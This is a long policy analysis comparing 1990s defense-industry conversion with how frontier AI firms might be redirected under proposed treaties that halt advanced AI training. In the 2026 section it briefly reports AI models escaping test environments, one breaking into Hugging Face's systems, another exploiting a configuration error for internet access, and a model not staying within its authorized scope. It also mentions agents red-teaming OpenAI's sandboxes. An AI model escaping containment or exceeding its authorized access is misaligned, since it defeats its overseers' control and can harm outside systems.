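The 39 percent missing from the rolls may not all have been unemployed, since someone who moved to Arizona, retired or opened a business would also be missing. Michael Dardia, one of the RAND researchers, later gave similar reasons why people might be missing from another set of California records. The figure also covers everyone who left aerospace, presumably including some who quit by choice.

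A more useful comparison is with workers in other industries. RAND's *Life After Cutbacks* examined whether aerospace workers had suffered more than workers in comparable industries. A later article, *Special Government Assistance to Defense-Dependent Industry Workers* (Schoeni and Dardia, 1998), reported that some aerospace workers had suffered substantially, but that their experiences were not appreciably different from those of other durable-goods workers. Schoeni and Dardia's companion paper, *Wage Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s*, followed 833,004 California workers and found losses similar to those in studies of other places and periods.

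Schoeni and Dardia concluded from these results that special help for defense workers was questionable. Powers and Markusen instead concluded that all displaced manufacturing workers needed better help. Both conclusions are compatible with the data, since defense workers and other manufacturing workers could have been served equally badly.

Evidence from Massachusetts gives less support for treating former defense workers like other laid-off workers. *Laid-Off Workers in a Time of Structural Change* found that former defense workers had the most severe adjustment costs of any group. Its results may differ from those of the California study because it covered only people who sought government help, while the California study used administrative records. Massachusetts defense workers could also have been more specialized, or their local economy less able to absorb them.

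A national study could have settled some of these questions. The government's regular survey of displaced workers covered the whole country, but its samples of about 3,800 people were too small to follow particular occupations in particular regions. Kodrzycki's data recorded pay only at the start of a new job, so they missed later raises.

The companies gave departing workers little help finding new jobs. GAO's *Defense Restructuring Costs* (1997) examined five defense mergers and acquisitions that had led about 15,000 workers to leave. Of the $89 million the companies had spent on benefits and services for these workers, most went to severance pay and only $4 million, or about $270 a person, went to helping them find work. GAO could not tell whether this help worked because the companies did not keep records of how many people found jobs or what they earned.

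### Engineers and production workers

Engineers seem to have kept more of their pay than machinists, though they did not necessarily find work faster. In the New England sample, professional, technical and managerial workers who found jobs had median hourly pay equal to 90 percent of their old pay, compared with 82 percent for production workers. The professional group took a median of 13 months to find work, and production workers took 11. Engineering and related jobs made up almost half of the professional group, which also included managers and computer staff.

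Former defense workers' new pay depended heavily on the type of job they found. Professionals who stayed in professional work earned 96 percent of their old pay on average, while professionals and production workers who moved into service jobs earned only 62 percent. Workers with a college degree also replaced more of their old pay, a median of 93 percent compared with 77 percent for those who had only finished high school.

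California's engineers had a particularly hard time early in the drawdown. A study of unemployment records by Paul Ong of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 41 percent of laid-off aerospace engineers were jobless for at least 27 weeks, just beyond the normal limit for unemployment benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness* reported that workers over 55 fared about as badly. *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers* (Thomas and Ong, 2002) also found that the state's displaced aerospace engineers were unemployed for long periods and earned less once they found new work.

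There is less evidence on where the engineers went. In New England, many engineers and software specialists did contract work through an agency or for their former employer, according to Kodrzycki. Some professionals set up consulting practices, usually to support themselves until they found a full-time job or qualified for a full pension. Some left Pittsfield, Massachusetts, after General Electric's layoffs because the town had few other professional jobs. But most laid-off workers at the centers she visited looked only locally, even when the centers advertised better opportunities elsewhere. A higher salary might not make up for selling a house at a loss or taking children out of school.

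Some engineers also thought commercial work, with its less exacting standards, would waste their abilities. Craft workers were bitter that nobody was hiring in their trades. Older people in both groups had more trouble finding work. In any given period, someone aged 55 or over was about 60 percent as likely to find a job as an otherwise similar person aged 35 to 44. Companies often laid off the least senior blue-collar workers first, so later layoffs affected more of the older ones.

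### Los Angeles and Connecticut

Los Angeles had far more displaced workers than its local agencies could easily handle. The region lost 127,000 jobs in defense-related industries between 1988 and 1994 (Oden, Markusen and colleagues, *Post Cold War Frontiers*, 1996). Los Angeles County lost nearly half of its aerospace jobs between 1989 and 1994, compared with about a quarter nationally (Los Angeles Times, 1996).

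Many of these workers were looking for jobs in an area where other employers paid less. The Economic Roundtable, whose researchers helped write *Post Cold War Frontiers*, concluded that growing industries such as entertainment, apparel and business services would not provide jobs as good as those lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* reports that 60 percent of the laid-off aerospace workers from the core Los Angeles area in Ong's study either remained unemployed or left the state. Like RAND's 39 percent, this figure combines people who could not find work with people who may have found a good job elsewhere.

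Local government in the Los Angeles area was split among 80 cities that often competed with each other, which made it harder to organize help. In 1995, 16 local training agencies formed a consortium that gave workers a wider choice of courses, but most of the layoffs had already happened.

Connecticut had more experience with factory closings, and its unions were closely involved. At United Technologies, a machinists' union helped oversee $14 million in federal retraining money. The company paid for a full-time union training coordinator, and workers could apply for unemployment benefits, get counseling and arrange training in one place. At General Dynamics' submarine yard in Groton, unions and the local training agency surveyed nearby employers and found a shortage of skilled workers. They helped laid-off shipbuilders build on the skills they had by getting certified for construction trades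 or taking short courses in computer-controlled machining and fiber-optic installation.

Powers and Markusen argue that places with long experience of industrial decline, such as Long Island and the New England states, were better prepared than California or Texas. That is a fair judgment about the programs, but Powers and Markusen do not show that workers in those places did better. Massachusetts had some of the strongest institutions, yet about half of the people in Kodrzycki's sample had not found a job through the centers after 18 months.

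The strength of the local economy may have mattered more. Workers who lost their jobs when their county's unemployment rate was one percentage point higher were about 20 percent less likely to find new ones in any given period. A comparison of Los Angeles and Connecticut would have to separate this effect from the quality of their programs, and none of the main studies does so.

### Training people before they lost their jobs

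Another approach was to train people while they still had jobs, as their employers looked for new business. The Labor Department tried this with nine experimental grants of $400,000 to $1 million between 1993 and 1995.

The Massachusetts project chose 20 firms that already had a plan for moving out of defense work. It taught production workers skills such as statistical quality control and trained managers and employees to work in teams. All but four firms finished the planned training, and most avoided layoffs and had stable or growing sales during it. In South Bend, Indiana, AM General and the United Auto Workers used a similar grant to improve production of a civilian version of the military Humvee. According to Powers and Markusen, the improvements prevented 400 planned layoffs.

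Some laid-off workers got their jobs back even though their company's new product had not sold. Chandler-Evans, a Connecticut company, used TRP and state funding to train its employees while developing a fuel control pump. By 1998 it had not found a market for the pump, but sales of its other commercial products had risen and it had recalled some laid-off workers.

Retraining laid-off workers was riskier when it prepared them for a single new industry. In late 1992, a machinists' union in Burbank, California, received a federal grant to prepare laid-off aerospace workers for jobs at electric vehicle companies. The union and one of these companies identified which aerospace skills the new jobs would use. Then regulators delayed the emissions rules that were supposed to create demand for the vehicles, and the start-ups that might have hired the workers struggled.

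These cases don't allow a fair comparison between training inside firms, which looks more successful, and retraining after a layoff. Firms in the Massachusetts project already had plans and managers willing to take part, so many might have avoided layoffs without the grants, while retraining programs served people who had already been laid off. Training inside firms could still be worthwhile if a layoff came later, because workers could take some of the skills to another job. To learn how much difference the training made, the Labor Department would have needed to follow similar firms that received no grants.

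Small suppliers seem to have been more interested in training than in other conversion help. *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors* (Vernez, Dardia and colleagues, 1996) found that few small suppliers in California had used federal conversion programs, but quite a few had received state money to retrain their workers.

### The late-1990s boom

Workers who lost their jobs later in the 1990s found a much better labor market. California's employment department followed 124,000 people laid off in 1996 and 1997, and nearly 77 percent found new jobs within a year. Their average pay was 15 percent higher than before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *That Job Layoff Might Really Be a Career Move* (2000). RAND had found average pay losses of 17 percent among aerospace and manufacturing workers earlier in the decade.

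Aerospace workers probably did not share in the average raise. Dardia calculated that people from several large manufacturing industries, including aerospace, electronics, apparel and food processing, took new jobs that paid 11 percent less on average. Construction and film workers had some of the largest gains, partly because their industries offered more hours.

The boom therefore seems to have made jobs much easier to find, but it did not restore the pay of many manufacturing workers. This somewhat supports CBO's view that strong growth was the "best solution" to defense conversion. But the state's study began with layoffs in 1996, so it cannot show whether people who lost aerospace jobs earlier in the decade ever caught up. Someone who was 55 in 1991 was over 60 by the time hiring was this strong, and may already have retired.

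## What could frontier AI firms still do under an agreement that restricts them?

Redirecting a frontier AI firm would mean moving its researchers, computer chips and money from developing more capable general-purpose models to permitted uses, the AI work an agreement still allowed, such as building specialized models for hospitals or looking for security flaws in software. A company that stopped training new models and kept selling its old ones would comply with the agreement, but it would not have redirected much, because the researchers and chips it had used to develop new models would be idle.

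No such agreement exists, but there are two detailed drafts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. The other draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. Because the drafts share an origin and much of their wording, they indicate what advocates of a long halt would permit. Governments might agree to something quite different.

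### The limits on training and research

Both drafts set limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. They measure chips against the H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Same |
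| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Same |
| Training between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Advance report; no reply within 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors; approved techniques only |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Same |
| Chip clusters larger than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities | Same |
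| Who decides | A new agency under a 15-country council, mostly by majority vote | A technical body under the US and China, each with a veto |
| Exceptions, such as medicine and self-driving cars | Two-thirds vote of the council | The technical body, subject to either veto |

The limit on new models is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. Companies could keep running those models but would have trouble replacing them with anything better. Training methods improve every year, so the later the agreement took effect, the more capable a model trained at the limit would be. After that, both drafts would restrict the research behind such improvements.

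Companies could not update their old models much either. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a data center with 100,000 H100s would use up the 10²³ FLOP allowance in about 17 minutes. Neither draft specifies whether several smaller training runs on the same model would count together, which would matter a lot to a company trying to keep a product current.

The procedures for medium-sized projects would differ greatly between the two proposals. Under the book's draft, a company could start after 30 days if the agency had neither replied nor extended the review. Under the MIRI proposal, an American company would have to show its code and training data to officials and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Many companies would probably stay below 10²² FLOP to avoid these requirements.

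The research rules are harder to apply. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict improvements to the methods behind frontier models that make AI more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It would also restrict research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues' narrower article covers methods that would significantly increase general capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing power needed, and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery. But their commentary calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including research on better algorithms for running models. In both drafts, officials would decide whether a restricted project could continue under monitoring or had to stop.

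### Who would bear the cost

Neither draft compensates companies for lost business or includes a plan for moving their employees into other work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips, or subsidize electricity for owners who moved their chips into monitored facilities. Owners could otherwise keep their chips and use them for permitted work. If the US government seized chips instead, the Constitution would require it to pay for them.

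Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could put technical experts out of work. They cite the International Science and Technology Center as an example of using incentives as well as penalties. The center was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful work. But Scher and colleagues do not propose a budget or an employer for the experts who might lose their jobs under their agreement.

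The halt could last for decades. Both drafts have unlimited duration, and Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after certain conditions were met, such as a long record of success in alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. A company would have to decide whether to keep its research teams together in case the rules changed, much as defense contractors had to judge whether military orders would return.

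### Lighter agreements and the case against restriction

Scher and colleagues also describe milder steps that could come before a full halt. The US and China would first track chips and study ways to verify compliance. They would then notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, including what the systems could do and where the data centers were. Neither country would have to share its models or the algorithms behind them.

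At this stage a company could still train a larger model. It would have less secrecy and more paperwork, but little reason to move its researchers to other work. Scher and colleagues offer these steps as one possible path to their full agreement and do not think transparency alone would prevent superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that any binding limit would have drawbacks. The world would give up beneficial AI capabilities, the US would lose its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The exceptions for medicine might not preserve the medical benefits. If a more capable general model turned out to be the best way to find new drugs, the specialized models allowed under those exceptions would be a poor substitute.

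Some opponents would prefer to build defenses against dangerous uses of AI, as societies do with most technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. Others worry that governments would abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think the greater danger is that one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

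Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or expects companies to solve alignment as they go, could reasonably reject the restrictions. The paper is not meant to persuade such readers, since it gives only general reasons for thinking alignment is difficult. Scher and colleagues also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. A company could much more easily survive a pause that short with its research teams intact.

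### Sorting the work of an AI firm

The two drafts settle the status of some activities and leave others open:

| Status | Activity | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly permitted | Running existing models for customers | Requires no new training, though inspectors would monitor the chips |
| Clearly permitted | Training small models | Below 10²² FLOP |
| Clearly permitted | Specialized medical or self-driving systems within the limits | Larger ones would need an exception |
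| Clearly restricted | Training a more capable general model | Would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with current methods |
| Clearly restricted | Research on better training methods for general models, or on faster AI chips | Both drafts name it |
| Disputed | Making existing models cheaper to run | The book's draft restricts it; the MIRI article and its commentary point in different directions |
| Disputed | Alignment research that requires training capable models | Safety evaluations can get exceptions, but better training methods could also increase capabilities |
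| Disputed | Agents that can help with AI research | They need no new training but could speed up banned work |

Most of what AI firms now sell falls in the first row, which may be less secure than the drafts suggest. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. But they warned that if models became able to automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement would need to control their use as well as their training.

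That situation is now closer. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Writing code is only part of AI research, and people may still have chosen most of the projects. But negotiators in late 2026 would have good reason to ask whether customers could run such models without supervision. Both drafts would require owners to switch off any chips if inspectors could not verify that they were free of banned work, even if customers were doing permitted work on them.

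### One product under the rules

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan for millions of autonomous collaborators that could handle assignments lasting weeks. A firm might want to sell such an agent to maintain a bank's software, using a model it had trained before the agreement.

If the existing model was good enough, the firm could probably start selling the agent right away. It could write new instructions and connect the model to the bank's systems, because neither would change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the agent needed more than 16 H100s, the firm would have to run it in a monitored data center.

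If the agent kept losing track of long assignments, the firm might want to train it further. A run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would take 16 H100s less than four days and need no approval. A run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would need a report under the book's draft, or approval from both countries' inspectors under the MIRI proposal. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would exceed the limit for existing models. The firm could ask for an exception, but neither draft includes banking software among its examples.

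Even the smallest training run could raise a problem under the research rules, because teaching an agent to keep track of a bank's software for weeks might also make it better at running AI experiments for weeks. Officials could reasonably treat the work as a specific application if the firm used a known technique on the bank's own records, but a new technique that improved planning on any long task would look much more like restricted research.

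The bank might also use the agent to develop its own AI. The firm could forbid this in its contract, but customers do not always comply. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, probably including other AI developers that trained models on Claude's answers. An agreement would give inspectors a reason to look for these customers too.

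### What Anthropic has at stake

The finances Anthropic had to disclose before a planned public share sale give an unusually detailed view of a frontier AI firm. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Companies normally publish interim figures, such as these nine-month results, without a full audit.

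The net loss for the same nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that was a noncash charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the charge reflects how much the notes rose in value as the company did. The underlying business was closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

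Existing models could therefore keep earning large sums under an agreement. Anthropic would also save much of what it spends on developing new models, and no rival could legally make Claude obsolete by training a much larger model.

Anthropic's harder problem is the computing power it has already agreed to pay for. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the company's total spending commitments at $900.9 billion. About $451.6 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $106 billion a year from October 2026. Around the end of that month, Anthropic's run-rate revenue, an unaudited projection of recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion. The payments start lower, with $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months, so the company is counting on growth to cover the later ones.

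Anthropic could use many of the chips it has committed to pay for to run existing models for more customers. But if demand depended on better models, it would be paying for chips it did not need. The suppliers include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Some of them also own or plan to buy Anthropic shares, so they could lose part of an investment as well as a customer. Neither draft addresses such contracts. Scher and colleagues would also allow the US and China to limit annual chip production, which could prevent suppliers from delivering the chips they had promised.

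Shareholders could lose more than one would expect from the company's current sales. NDTV Profit reports that the company was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion, around 12 times its run-rate revenue. Cyprus Mail cited unnamed investors who had earlier valued it at $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion a week before. At any of these prices, investors were paying mainly for future growth, and an agreement would remove the growth they expected from more capable models.

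Other companies were taking on similar risks. Cyprus Mail reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX had signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. The more such obligations companies take on before an agreement, the more reason they will have to oppose it or demand compensation.

### The pauses and staff moves of 2026

AI firms made a few small shifts of their own in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by Yang, adds that OpenAI reassigned many researchers and much of its computing power to alignment research and monitoring, and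 that its largest training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and the company's internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on October 1.

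During that pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its secure environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. This work was useful for people and models that already existed, and both drafts would probably permit it. But OpenAI was repairing its own systems so that it could return to training. An 11-day pause shows little about whether a company could support its researchers on security work for years, or who would pay for it.

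Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Shelving a model can cost a company sales without changing what its researchers do, because they can keep working on the next one.

Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work comes closer to redirection, but it involved only about 3 percent of a workforce of roughly 5,300, estimated from the company's revenue per employee. An agreement would also affect product engineers less than the researchers who train new models. The engineers could keep improving services built on existing models, while the researchers would need other work.

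## Which findings from the 1990s apply to redirecting AI firms?

Neither of the two draft agreements includes a conversion program for AI firms, so anyone who wants one has to build the case. It would probably go like this:

1. Restricting frontier AI would cost AI firms income.
2. Their staff, chips and models would have value in permitted uses.
3. The firms would redeploy them there and not shrink, merge, lobby or wait.
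4. Public money would affect that choice.
5. Firms that expected such help would put up less resistance to an agreement.

A subsidy for redeploying researchers can only make a difference to firms that are close to undecided. It is wasted on firms that would redeploy their researchers anyway and on firms that no affordable sum could persuade.

Applying the evidence on conversion aid to AI firms is mostly inference, because the closest published comparisons between AI firms and the 1990s are not about helping firms enter civilian markets. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, a personal blog post from March 2026, discusses the merger wave, when by his count 51 prime contractors became five. Scher and colleagues cite the center that employed former Soviet weapons scientists.

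### What investors would lose

Defense contractors lost orders, so they needed new revenue or lower costs almost immediately. Under both drafts, AI firms could keep selling their existing models while saving much of what they spend on developing new ones, so their profits might rise at first.

Their shareholders could still lose a great deal. Suppose a firm will earn $10 billion next year and its investors want a 10 percent annual return. A standard formula for the firm's value divides next year's profit by the difference between that return and the expected growth rate. If investors expect profits to grow by 8 percent a year indefinitely, the firm is worth $500 billion. If an agreement lowers expected growth to 2 percent, it is worth $125 billion. Shareholders would lose three-quarters of the value of their shares even if the firm kept all its customers.

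The effect on a real firm might be smaller, because many businesses have not yet adopted existing models. But Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion in late 2026, and a 10 percent fall from that would cost its investors $100 billion. After adjusting for inflation, that is nearly three times the $16.5 billion that went to the whole Initiative over five years.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, argues that the capital behind AI companies "bets on speed" and will not let them slow down. The argument concerns voluntary restraint. Shareholders could not overrule a treaty once it was in force, but they would have strong reason to fight it beforehand.

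An agreement would cost AI firms and their owners money, but much of the loss would be expected growth, which the programs of the 1990s never tried to replace. Those programs paid for retraining, community planning and a share of research costs, but they did not compensate shareholders for the growth they had expected from the Reagan buildup.

### Customers, chips and researchers

One of the main explanations for failed conversion was that contractors did not know how to sell to civilians. That explanation applies much less to frontier AI firms, which already have household and business customers. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from CNAS, a national security research institute in Washington, lists four markets these firms are pursuing: businesses, consumers, governments and their own internal operations.

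An agreement would probably reduce internal use most, since frontier AI firms use their models partly for AI research. The other three markets could continue, but CNAS is uncertain whether frontier model developers will find sustainable business models.

An AI firm that can sell a general model to a hospital might still need a partner with patient records and experience of clinical trials to build a diagnostic system that doctors can rely on. A program for AI firms could keep TRP's team requirement, but the partners would need to bring different skills.

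Computer chips should be easier to redirect than a shipyard, because most chips that can train a model can also run one. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the training methods of 2025, chips connected by low-bandwidth cables could still run models but not train large ones. AI chips are also useful for only a few years, so a surplus would shrink quickly if firms stopped replacing old ones. Defense units, by contrast, still had far more floor space than they needed years after laying off their workers. The buildings, power supplies and purchase contracts behind the chips would last longer than the chips themselves.

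The value of existing models depends on when an agreement takes effect. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers rules based on the proposal by Scher and colleagues. These rules would let companies keep running today's models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone had already created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to search for banned work or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor small clusters that could run the dangerous model. A firm that delayed an agreement might therefore be allowed to continue less of its business under it.

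Researchers who develop new training methods would be the hardest to place, but there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff, with probably only hundreds critical to frontier development. The head of one Amazon research lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. These numbers have probably grown since, but they are tiny compared with the 1.4 million private-sector defense jobs lost between 1987 and 1996.

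The experience of defense engineers suggests that AI researchers could find work but might take a pay cut. AI researchers have broader skills than missile designers, but much of their pay probably reflects their ability to improve general-purpose models, the work an agreement would restrict. Their shares in their employers might lose value at the same time.

### Would AI firms redeploy or wait?

Defense contractors also had assets they could have converted to civilian use, but many chose not to. Some bought competitors or looked for foreign buyers, and General Dynamics shrank. Powers and Markusen report that the drawdown eliminated 923,000 manufacturing jobs, more than the estimated 815,000 that the military buildup of the 1980s had created.

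Waiting out the restrictions would be more attractive to AI firms than waiting out the cuts was to contractors in the 1990s, who mostly thought the cuts were permanent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals to limit AI development envision an end to the agreement, because broad restrictions would mean giving up so many benefits. How to end or weaken an agreement has received little attention, so a firm would not know how long it had to wait.

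Researchers have analyzed a plan in which the United States and China would pause frontier AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Oden and Markusen found that defense firms took two to seven years to change direction, so an AI firm that began converting on the first day of the pause might finish just as frontier development restarted. Boeing Vertol and General Electric's missile division gave up civilian work when military orders returned, and AI firms would have a similar reason to resume frontier development.

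Keeping a research team together would also be cheap for a large AI firm. Retaining 500 key researchers at $2 million each per year would cost $1 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in the fall of 2026. The salary figure is an assumption, but it would have to be several times higher to make waiting unaffordable. A defense contractor that kept a missile plant ready had to pay for the building and a far larger workforce out of shrinking sales.

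Firms would have less reason to wait out restrictions that had no end date. But both drafts would lift the restrictions under certain conditions, and firms would have a strong interest in persuading governments that those conditions had been met.

Shrinking would be less of a problem for AI firms than it was for defense firms. A firm that dismissed its training researchers, kept selling its existing models and paid the savings to shareholders would have converted very little, but it would have lost some of its ability to resume banned work, which is what an agreement needs. In the 1990s, advocates of conversion objected to shrinking because it left workers and towns without employers. That objection would still apply to AI staff, but there would be fewer of them than in defense, and many would have good prospects elsewhere.

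Mergers would leave inspectors with fewer companies to watch, but a merged firm would control more chips and researchers than either of its predecessors. CNAS warns that a near-monopoly at any level of the AI industry could become too big to fail and erode the government's power over it. The government would also find it harder to refuse such a firm's requests for exceptions.

Some staff and technology might go to the military instead of civilian customers, the opposite of defense conversion. Breaking Defense's *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?* reports that experts thought the Pentagon could pick up AI technology and talent cheaply if commercial investment collapsed. An agreement that reduced the value of AI firms could have the same effect as a market crash. Both drafts would apply the training limits to governments as well, but Scher and colleagues would allow foreign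 inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, so researchers who moved to military laboratories might become harder to monitor.

### When a subsidy changes nothing

It was hard to tell how much TRP changed what companies did, because many winners said the grants had only sped up existing plans. This problem would probably be worse with AI firms. A contractor that had never sold to civilians might not have entered a new market without help. A frontier AI firm already earns billions from civilian customers. Its skill at selling to them makes it easier to redirect, but also makes it likely to build profitable medical or banking products without a grant, which weakens the case for giving it one.

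The size of the grants would also matter. TRP's first-round awards averaged about $2.9 million. A grant of that size could matter a lot to a company of 100 people but would hardly affect a decision at a firm with Anthropic's revenue. Small AI developers might respond to it, but most do not train frontier models and would have less to convert.

Public money could do more for permitted work that has no obvious buyer. Free software that many companies depend on may contain security flaws that nobody is paid to find, and a treatment for a disease found mainly in poor countries may never earn back its development costs. Alignment research has few direct customers. If a government wanted frontier researchers to do such work for years, it would have to pay for it.

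The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closer than the other to providing this money. It would let member countries contribute voluntarily to the agency that ran the treaty, for purposes that include alignment research and beneficial uses of safe AI. But it does not set an amount, and a laboratory could not plan around voluntary contributions the way chipmakers planned around guaranteed Pentagon orders.

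### Preserving the wrong capacity

TRP is also a poor model for an AI program because one of its purposes was to preserve the ability to make weapons. According to Cooper, the law behind it called for an industrial base that could equip the armed forces, maintain advanced military research and rebuild the capacity to produce military equipment. Congress also wanted the programs supporting these aims to preserve industrial and technical skills. This made sense for a country that might need to rearm. A contractor that sold infrared cameras to fire departments could keep its engineers employed and its production line open until the Army wanted more cameras.

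An agreement on frontier AI would need nearly the opposite. It would be safer if firms gradually lost the ability to resume banned development, or at least could not resume it quickly. Scher and colleagues define "breakout time" as the time between a group starting to build a superintelligence and succeeding. Permitted work could shorten breakout time if it kept research teams together and paid for more chips.

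*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyzes the pause from 2035 to 2040, shows how this could happen even if everyone complied. In its model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that began cheating in secret later in the pause could reach the frozen frontier faster, even if it started from just as far behind. The trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. If it kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would be about two months after five years.

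The paper is about computing power in general, and its exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. But if the government bought large amounts of permitted AI, firms would order more chips to supply it, and the more successful the program was, the faster breakout time might shrink. Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's council cap chip production at a level that allowed old chips to be replaced and approved uses to expand modestly. A conversion program would have to fit under that cap.

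Monitoring would reduce the danger. The same authors considered shutting down chip production or destroying existing chips, which would lengthen breakout time, but preferred to keep the chips in use under inspection because people would benefit from them. Inspection can reveal secret training, but it cannot stop training by a government that withdraws from the agreement and keeps the chips on its territory. That government could train models on every chip bought for hospitals or banks, except those that can only run models.

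Keeping teams together makes it harder to keep them away from banned work. Advocates for laid-off workers often preferred what Pages called internal conversion, because it could save jobs in the same town. An AI agreement might work better with external conversion, in which people take their skills elsewhere. A firm could not easily reassemble 200 researchers who had taken jobs at 50 hospitals, universities and software companies, but it might need only a few weeks to return them to banned work if they had moved together to a drug discovery project.

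However, scattered researchers would be harder to track. Both drafts would have officials monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics and place permanent auditors in some former AI research organizations. A fully converted firm might therefore still have auditors in its offices. Defense contractors complained that Pentagon auditors raised their costs in civilian markets, and converted AI firms could make the same complaint.

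ARPA cut Hi-Shear's funding when one of the company's rescue tools no longer needed military pyrotechnics. In a program to redirect AI firms, officials should instead count it in a firm's favor if its medical product no longer needs a frontier research team.

### Did aid ever soften opposition?

Procurement budgets started falling in the mid-1980s, but Congress did not provide conversion money until 1990, and the Initiative began only in 1993. Contractors never had to decide whether to accept the cuts in exchange for aid, because Congress did not need their consent and they had already lost many of their orders by the time most of the money was available. The 1990s therefore offer almost no direct evidence on whether a promise of aid would make AI firms more willing to accept an agreement.

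Some evidence suggests that the aid itself had political support. Stowsky, in Issues in Science and Technology, writes that the Clinton administration presented TRP as the centerpiece of its conversion effort to "cement support" for it. High expectations helped it pass Congress quickly. The early coalition included companies hurt by foreign competition, defense researchers worried about dependence on foreign suppliers, and labor and peace groups. But support for a spending program does not show that anyone dropped their opposition to defense cuts, and labor and peace groups had never been the main opponents of those cuts.

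Contractors kept seeking military orders while conversion aid was available, and in 1996, three years into the Initiative, Congress added money for older weapons such as the Seawolf submarine. The pressure for more weapons might have been stronger without the aid, but nobody measured the aid's effect on it.

The programs that kept their political support had well-organized beneficiaries. Stowsky contrasts TRP with the flat-panel display initiative, which survived in smaller form because a specific industry defended it. AI firms are few and well funded, so they could easily organize to defend a subsidy, but they could also take the money and continue to oppose the restrictions. To prevent that, a government could make payments depend on compliance with a treaty in force, but this condition would not require firms to support a treaty still under negotiation.

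Efforts to employ Soviet weapons scientists do not settle the question either. The help arrived after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the scientists' institutes had lost much of their funding, so the scientists, like the contractors, did not give up their work in return for a promise.

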